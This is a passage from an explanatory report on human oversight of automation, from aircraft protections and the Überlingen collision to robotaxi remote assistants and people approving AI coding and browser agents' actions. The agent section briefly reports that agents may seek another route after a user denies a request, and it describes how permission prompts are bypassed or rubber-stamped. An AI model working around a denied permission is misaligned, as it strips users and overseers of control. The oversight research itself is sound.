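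The method's main advantage is that engineers can verify the monitor, the backup and the switch without verifying the primary controller, so they can update a neural network without repeating the whole safety proof. The same advantage holds when the primary controller is a person, whom nobody can verify. Some F-16 fighters carry a system that pulls the aircraft up when the pilot is about to fly into the ground, though the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. Alves and colleagues propose a monitor that watches both the pilot and the automation, using simple rules such as keeping the landing gear up above 5,000 feet except in emergencies.

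The proof holds only if the model of the machine is accurate and the sensors work. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a navigation fault must not cause a ground-avoidance system to roll an aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground. Engineers must also be able to say which states are safe, which is straightforward for a wall but much harder for a pedestrian who may step off the kerb.

### Airbus's limits on pilots

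Airliners have used flight-envelope protection since the 1980s. In normal operation, the flight computers of an Airbus A320 prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, exceeding 2.5 times the force of gravity or flying at an angle of attack that would stall the wings. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back and get close to the steepest climb the aircraft can safely make, without judging where the limit is. The Boeing 777's controls resist a pilot who approaches the limits, but the pilot can exceed them by using more force.

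In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, and the captain landed his A320 on the Hudson River. Everyone on board survived. The aircraft's flight-control software, which limits the pilot's commands, both helped and hindered him. The NTSB found that it let him pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, but also that it weakened his nose-up commands just before the aircraft touched the water.

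A hard limit becomes dangerous when the computers have the wrong data. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze as it climbed out of Bilbao. Because the two frozen sensors agreed, the computers used their readings, wrongly calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and pushed the nose down. It descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute before the pilots levelled off, and they had to keep pulling on the stick to stay level. They stopped this by switching off part of the air-data system, which put the computers into a mode without this protection.

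The Lufthansa crew faced much the same fault as the 737 MAX crews, and a backup sensor did not prevent it. But they were higher and had time to consult technicians on the ground. A machine that can block its operator still needs an override that the operator knows about and can reach. Overriding it also carries a risk, because a pilot without the protection can make the mistakes it was meant to prevent, as on Air France 447.

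### Überlingen

Authority that depends on the situation works only if everyone follows the same rule. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 60 passengers were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects other aircraft and, if a collision is close, gives the pilots a spoken instruction to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

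BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute.

| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned of traffic | TCAS warned of traffic | |
| 43 | | | Told the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS ordered a descent, which the pilot began about two seconds later | Began to descend, just as TCAS ordered a climb | |
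| 33 | | Co-pilot pointed out the order to climb; the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down | |
| 29 | | Acknowledged the controller and kept descending | Repeated the instruction, then described the other aircraft as on the right when it was on the left |
| 22 | TCAS ordered a faster descent | | |
| 13 | Reported the TCAS descent by radio | | Missed the report |
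| 8 | | TCAS ordered a faster climb; the crew kept descending | |
| 0 | Collided at 34,890 feet | Collided at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system and put the radar into a reduced mode without its visual conflict warning. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through by phone.

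The controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but the BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. Following either the controller or TCAS would probably have been enough, but the aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

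The Tupolev crew was operating under unclear rules, which BFU called incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal reported that both crews followed their own countries' procedures, and that an international clause let pilots use their "best judgement" to resolve a conflict. Another FlightGlobal account went further and argued that the international documents at the time gave precedence to the controller.

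#### The rule change

A similar conflict had occurred over Japan on 31 January 2001, when a crew manoeuvred against its TCAS order and two large airliners nearly collided. Investigators published their report on that incident on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) records that the UN's aviation agency wrote to governments in August 2002, asking them to stress that pilots must follow a TCAS order and never manoeuvre against it, even if a controller tells them to. ICAO strengthened its operating procedures in 2003, and from November that year its standards required airlines' operations manuals to cover use of the system and training for it.

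There are good reasons to rank TCAS above the controller. The controller may not know that TCAS has issued an order, and a pilot who disobeys it may hit the other aircraft, which is following the matching order. The controller's radar also updates more slowly, according to a safety notice reported by FlightGlobal. The pilot may disobey a TCAS order only if following it would endanger the aircraft. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, gave collision with terrain as an example of such danger, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

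Pilots hear a spoken order from TCAS when authority passes from the controller to the machine. The Patriot officer in 2003 had no such reminder that his batteries were in automatic mode. Similarly, the controller at Überlingen would learn of a TCAS order only if he heard a pilot report it. The BFU recommended developing a way to send these orders to controllers automatically.

### What the EU AI Act requires

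Few fields have rules as exact as those for TCAS. The European Union's AI Act sets a general requirement instead. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and border control. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate for the system, the people overseeing it must be able to:

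- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for signs of malfunction
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Another article requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

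These duties do not apply yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Cars, trains and aircraft remain under their own safety legislation, although the European Commission must take Article 14 into account when it adds AI rules to that legislation.

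Article 14 gives the human the final decision and lists several things that person needs to make it. It doesn't specify what share of the machine's failures the person has to catch.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, thinks requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most people cannot do what the policies expect of them. They often accept wrong recommendations, and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the decision worse. The requirement still makes a flawed algorithm look safe, so a government can adopt one it would otherwise struggle to defend. If the algorithm then causes harm, officials and vendors can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

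The paper *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* shows how easily oversight can become a formality. An English local authority used software to analyse care workers' notes and find older people at risk of falling. To satisfy data protection law, the project team considered having a practitioner read the notes of everyone the software had selected. Others proposed checking the list in a spreadsheet for people who had died or lived in care homes. A human would do the spreadsheet check, but it would not test whether the software had judged anyone's risk correctly. Neither check would find people the software had missed.

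European data protection authorities had tried to rule out such token checks. Their guidance, which the paper quotes, requires a person with the "authority and competence to change the decision". But a person can have both and still agree with the machine every time, out of habit or lack of time.

#### Testing the person as a safeguard

One reply to Green is that engineers can measure how often human oversight fails, as they can with any other safeguard. After the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop "robust tools and methods" for validating assumptions about how pilots respond to dangerous failures (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). The same approach could work for a clerk who reviews an algorithm's decisions. A tester would plant wrong recommendations among the real ones, then count how many the clerk catches and how many correct recommendations the clerk rejects.

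A convincing test needs many planted failures. If a reviewer catches all 300, the tester can be about 95% confident that the reviewer's true miss rate is below 1%, because a reviewer who missed 1% would have only a 5% chance of catching all of them. If the reviewer catches all of only 30 planted failures, the tester can conclude only that the miss rate is probably below 10%.

Realism is a bigger difficulty. If the machine fails once in 10,000 cases, a realistic test would need three million cases to collect 300 failures. Planting failures more often saves time but makes reviewers more alert than usual. Airport security has the same problem when it inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Such tests can therefore give stronger evidence of bad oversight than of good oversight.

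Neogi and colleagues report that regulators asked two standards committees to address assumptions about crews after the 737 MAX accidents, but that even the aviation industry still had no established best practice for validating them. Green would accept the principle of validating such assumptions, since he wants agencies to show that their oversight works before they use an algorithm. His objection still applies to any law that accepts a person's presence as sufficient evidence that oversight works, and Article 14 does not specify a test that would prevent this.

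### The moral crumple zone

Neogi and colleagues describe a mismatch in which one agent carries out a task and another is responsible for the result. The responsible agent then has to monitor the other, which adds work. A driver supervising a car's steering software and a clerk signing off an algorithm's decisions are both in this position.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident despite having had limited control over what the system did. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish based the idea on cases that included the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in the United States and the crash of Air France 447.

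#### The Uber operator

After a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018, only the car's human operator faced criminal charges, although Uber's own decisions had contributed to the crash. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

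Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes people who are blamed for something they could hardly control. It only partly fits the operator, who could see the road and had working brakes, and so deserved some of the blame. The legal outcome does fit the term, because she was held criminally responsible and the people who had designed her job were not.

Courts sometimes hold people other than the operator responsible. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court in 2007 convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, including three managers who received suspended prison sentences. A man who lost his wife and children in the collision had killed the controller in 2004.

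#### Tesla and the Benavides case

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control and kept the car from braking.

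Tesla argued that the driver alone had caused the crash. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what the system could do. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

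The verdict counts against a strong version of Elish's claim, because the jury assigned most of the responsibility to the driver but still held the manufacturer partly responsible. However, it is only one verdict, and it came from a civil case, where jurors could divide responsibility by percentage. A criminal court must decide each defendant's guilt separately, and in Arizona only the operator was charged.

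The crash also shows a weakness in always letting the human overrule the machine. The car treated pressure on the accelerator as the driver's decision to take over its speed, but he was looking for his phone and had made no such decision. A system that gives its operator the last word needs some way to tell deliberate commands from accidental ones. UN Regulation 157 addresses this in a limited way by requiring a Level 3 car to check that a driver who takes the wheel is attentive.

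## Remote operators who help many vehicles

Most of the operators described so far sat in or near the one machine they looked after. Driverless taxi companies instead employ operators in an office, possibly in another country, who help whichever car needs them next. The cars are Level 4, so they should be able to reach a minimal risk condition without an operator, but the companies still depend on operators to get stuck cars moving again.

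### Remote assistance and remote driving

A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates a car over a data link while watching video from its cameras. A person giving remote assistance only answers a question or suggests a path, and the car's software does the driving.

The difference between driving a vehicle remotely and advising its software matters most when the link is slow. A remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and each command takes time to travel back. If the delay is 250 milliseconds in each direction, a car moving at 10 mph covers about 2.2 metres before the remote driver's braking takes effect, even if the driver reacts instantly. At 30 mph, it covers 6.7 metres. Advice can arrive half a second late without much harm, as long as the software keeps monitoring the road and can reject the advice.

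#### One request from start to finish

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Their replies appear in one file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), the answer from a driverless truck company. Waymo's letter in the same file describes how a request works at Alphabet's robotaxi company:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle it may need to drive around, and sends a request. It may do this even when the software is confident enough to proceed.
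2. A dispatch system passes the request to a free assistant who is certified for that kind of question.
3. The assistant reviews the situation and sends an answer. Meanwhile, the software stays in control of the car, and it usually resolves the question before the answer arrives.
4. If the software still needs the answer, it checks it against current conditions and then uses or rejects it.
5. The assistant returns to the pool, and the next request may come from a different car.

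The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Waymo gives the example of a car that waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Assistants do not watch the cars between requests, and Waymo does not expect them to prevent collisions. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck and slightly injured a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road between stopped vehicles in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car braked before the impact. A remote assistant in Michigan then phoned the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

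#### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained assistant can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. This comes close to remote driving, though Waymo does not call it that. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

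Tesla gives its remote staff more control. They can change a car's path or move it a short way forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it. Tesla's letter says they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla's software checks the quality of the connection before accepting commands.

Tesla says remote driving lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. This is a real advantage. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department told city supervisors that firefighters sometimes have to move a stalled Waymo because the company's remote staff cannot. But a Tesla employee driving a car at 10 mph needs a fast link, unlike an assistant answering a question, and Tesla did not tell Markey how long its delays are.

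### The Markey report

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. None of the companies would disclose how often its remote staff intervene. The report also compares the delays between car and remote assistant, which most of the companies supplied.

| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
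| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms (median) |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to assistant, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given |

This report comes from one senator, Markey, who planned to introduce a bill on the subject. His office did no testing of its own and relied on the companies' letters and follow-up correspondence. In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) also conceded that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

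The report criticises Waymo in particular because about half of its assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo replied that it trains them on local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks, such as dealing with a collision, for staff in the United States. It also argued that the network affects delay much more than distance does, since its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. By Waymo's own figures, the overseas delay is still 100 milliseconds longer, which supports Markey's point that sending requests abroad takes extra time.

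But a tenth of a second makes little difference to an exchange that takes several seconds, especially if the car is stopped. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. Delay figures would therefore be most useful for Tesla, but the company did not provide any.

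The companies' refusal to say how often people intervene is more serious. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the number of requests reveals little, because the software resolves most of them by itself. May Mobility said that companies measure interventions differently, so comparisons could mislead. Both objections have some merit, but a company could publish the number of answers that changed what a car did, along with the definition it used. Motional disclosed only that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This shows that its software has improved at one task, but it doesn't show how often its cars need help.

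Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Mackworth's results do not show which schedule is safer, because answering requests is less monotonous than watching his clock. Neither company published error rates that would allow a comparison.

### The Austin school bus

All seven companies told Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, is evidence against this. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video.

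At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed the bus, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

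The car had correctly stopped before the remote assistant answered. Without an answer, it would probably have stayed where it was, at least for a while. The answer was therefore a needless override, and it could have been deadly because the car's caution was protecting the children.

The assistant is unlikely to have lacked an American licence or seen an outdated picture because of a slow connection, both possibilities that Markey raises in his report. The assistant worked in Michigan, at one of Waymo's faster centres, and a delay of a fraction of a second cannot explain why the assistant missed signals that were still active when the car drove off. The NTSB has not said what the assistant saw on the screen or why the answer was wrong.

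#### Why the software did not reject the answer

Software can reject a remote assistant's advice only if it has evidence against it. If the assistant suggests a path that a cyclist is blocking, the sensors can detect the cyclist. The safeguard is weakest on the question sent to the assistant, because the software lacked the evidence to settle it. For example, if the software can't reliably detect whether a bus's signals are active, it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

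The software would not have to treat the answer as final, though. Suppose, hypothetically, that it puts the chance of active signals at 90% and that assistants answer this kind of question wrongly 2% of the time. Among cases where the assistant says "No", the signals are in fact active in

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%.

At those odds, driving on is better only if passing a loading bus does less than about 5.4 times the harm of waiting unnecessarily. An unnecessary wait lasts a minute or two, so the car should stay stopped. If a second assistant also independently answered "No", the chance of active signals would fall to about 0.4%. A company could therefore require answers from two assistants before a car leaves a stop that may be protecting someone, much as the EU AI Act requires two people to confirm some biometric matches. The second answer would take more staff time,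 and it would help less if both assistants were looking at the same unclear picture.

#### Later findings

The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January 2026 that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a result in early 2027.

Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars in December 2025 because of similar incidents. It had finished updating the cars on 17 November, eight weeks before the Oltorf Street incident. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) also reports this query. According to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a summary of the agency's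 filing on the blog Bot Mutiny, most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The query is not a finding of fault, and it does not establish how many of the incidents involved a remote assistant.

Comparisons with human drivers do not excuse a procedure that turned a correct stop into a violation. Waymo says it is safer around school buses than human drivers, and its safety chief cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on Oltorf Street were ordinary cars.

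### How many cars one person can help

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a way to estimate this in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). They called the number of robots one person can handle the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time (IT), which is how long the person then has to spend on it:

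fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT.

If a car drives for 20 minutes between requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, one person can help (1,200 + 30)/30 = 41 cars, a number called the fan-out. Doubling the driving time between requests or halving the time an answer takes would almost double the fan-out, to 81.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. Assuming each request takes 30 seconds to answer and every car is on the road, the assistants could keep up only if each car needed help no more than once every 21 minutes or so. That minimum interval could be shorter because some cars are parked, or longer because some of the 70 assistants handle collisions and calls from the police. The actual neglect time is unknown because all seven companies declined to disclose how often their cars request help.

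Fan-out is also an upper limit, because it assumes that each car needs help just as the assistant becomes free. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added the time that drones spend waiting for their operator. Their estimates of how many drones one person could control fell by up to 67%.

#### When every car asks at once

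A large pool of assistants copes well with requests that arrive independently. At 30 seconds per answer, 70 assistants can handle 140 requests a minute. If requests average 100 a minute, the count typically varies by only about 10 either way, so queues are rare and short.

This reasoning fails when one event affects the whole fleet. Suppose all 3,000 cars send a request at the same moment. The assistants can answer 70 every half minute, so the last cars wait about 21 minutes before anyone looks at their request, and the average wait is about 10 minutes. To answer every car within two minutes, the company would need 750 assistants, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day.

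A smaller overload takes longer to become serious. If 160 requests arrive each minute and assistants can answer 140, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than eight minutes to reach an assistant. The delay is short at first, so a manager may not realise how bad it will become.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights there dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the company had also programmed them to ask a remote assistant for confirmation in some cases, a precaution from its early days on the road. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer stood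 still at junctions.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car then drove on by itself, and staff or tow trucks had to retrieve most of the rest. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Some accounts report the number of stops as the number of cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. But a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so those cars must have averaged about two long stops each.

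If 800 cars had each sent one request at the same moment, 70 assistants taking 30 seconds per answer would have reached the last car in about five and a half minutes. The actual event was more like the slower overload. A car that received an answer could soon reach another dark junction and send another request, and Waymo's managers told supervisors that the cars performed well early on and that delays built up towards evening. Waymo has not published the number of requests or the waiting times, so outsiders cannot check how closely the example matches the event.

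SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars also hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its responses to hotline calls.

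Data-link delay contributed little to the 1,593 stops, each of which lasted at least 120 seconds. A message to the Philippines takes a quarter of a second. The number of assistants and the number of questions they received mattered far more than where they worked, although supervisors pressed Waymo about its overseas staff.

#### Reducing the number of questions

Waymo says it has improved its staffing for large incidents, though it would not give San Francisco supervisors a figure. Its change to the cars is more important. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a manager said the company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, so cars at dark signals don't need to contact an assistant.

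This replaces thousands of separate questions with one decision, which is the only practical way to handle a surge this large. But a mistake in that decision would affect every car at once. Police officers were directing traffic at some junctions that night, for example, and a car set to treat every dark signal as a four-way stop would still have to recognise an officer waving it back.

Zoox said in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will take robotaxis out of service if necessary. That works if demand for help rises gradually, but cars already on the road when traffic lights fail still have to get out of the way. Some Waymo cars could not, because other Waymo cars were blocking them. Stanford CIS, the law school centre, noted that staff may have to free cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

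A California law passed in 2024 required companies to have a phone line by 1 July 2026 on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Three days after that deadline, San Francisco had another traffic breakdown involving Waymo's cars. KQED reports that a city supervisor has submitted a letter of inquiry about it.

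## People who approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, changing files or clicking through a website. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the user of an agent has to supervise it while trying to get their own work done. Waymo's remote assistants, by contrast, only have to answer the cars.

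### How an agent asks for permission

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way of handling each thing the agent wants to do:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a command that deletes old files.
2. The software around the agent checks the action against fixed rules. It blocks forbidden actions and immediately runs low-risk ones, such as reading a file.
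3. For anything else, it shows the developer a permission prompt and waits.
4. The developer approves or refuses. Many tools also let them approve all similar actions for the rest of the session.
5. If the developer approves, the software runs the action and the agent uses the result to choose its next step.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners decide whether to approve agents' actions, reports that agents can look for another way to proceed when a user denies a request.

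Instead of approving each action, users can let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. This takes less effort, but they have to notice the problem without being asked to check, and may do so only after the damage is done.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with its Claude models, including sessions in its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did it in over 40%.

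More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but step in when needed instead of approving each step. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. And people who stayed for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start than those who quit sooner.

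Many interruptions have nothing to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The interruption rate also leaves out every mistake that nobody noticed.

### What a high approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The company suspects approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve.

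The approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer catches dangerous commands, because most commands are probably harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%. A reviewer who approves 97% refuses 30 commands in 1,000, but the dangerous one may not be among them.

Users rejected the plans Claude Code presented for approval 39% of the time, more often than they refused commands. This doesn't show that they refuse too few commands, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste. Approval doesn't prove trust either, and *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a tool shouldn't treat them as permission to stop asking.

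Many users turn off some or all of the permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. These reports can't show how much automatic approval raises the risk, because they leave out the sessions that went well.

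### Whether reviewers catch bad actions

To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding exercise. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automatic screening blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers refused only six that the screening would have allowed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

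The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own code may be more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it gives no figure for how often the testers refused safe commands. But even reviewers who caught three times as many dangerous commands would have missed more than half of them.

#### Checking finished work

Reviewing finished work gives people more time, but they still miss a lot. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

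In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did more than run the supplied checks, but a targeted check produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed this, because the total should have been zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. In five of the 35 cases, the programmer did not recognise what the evidence meant.

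A visible failure made programmers more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Feedback may have helped more. After seeing their results for the first three tasks, the programmers fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%, although practice could also explain the improvement.

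*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the supplied checks missed all the hidden defects, and the instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

#### Agents that use a browser

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a technology company run three errands at once with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The agent shows its plan, lists its steps and asks for approval before irreversible actions. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts produced a wrong result. One participant got the wrong pizza order after trusting a log that listed three added items when the browser showed two.

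The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the old display.

Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants used websites designed to manipulate them. They did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent. Supervision improved avoidance of the manipulation, but it was mentally demanding and tended to narrow participants' attention.

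#### Reviewers over several months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared software. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of reviews and the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient.

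Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, in which repetition dulled the reviewers' attention. But they did not measure code quality. If the agents improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more and comment less, so the study does not establish that reviewers approved more bad code.

### Why agents are harder to supervise than vehicles

A person approving an agent's action often sees only a line of text. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts of this kind contributed to 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Checking the finished program may not help either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. An agent could, for example, open a private file while writing a program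 that has nothing wrong with it.

More severe failures may also be harder to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about different kinds of failure, and the kinds they rated as more severe were also those they considered harder to notice. The study recorded users' opinions and did not test whether they could detect the failures.

#### Long tasks

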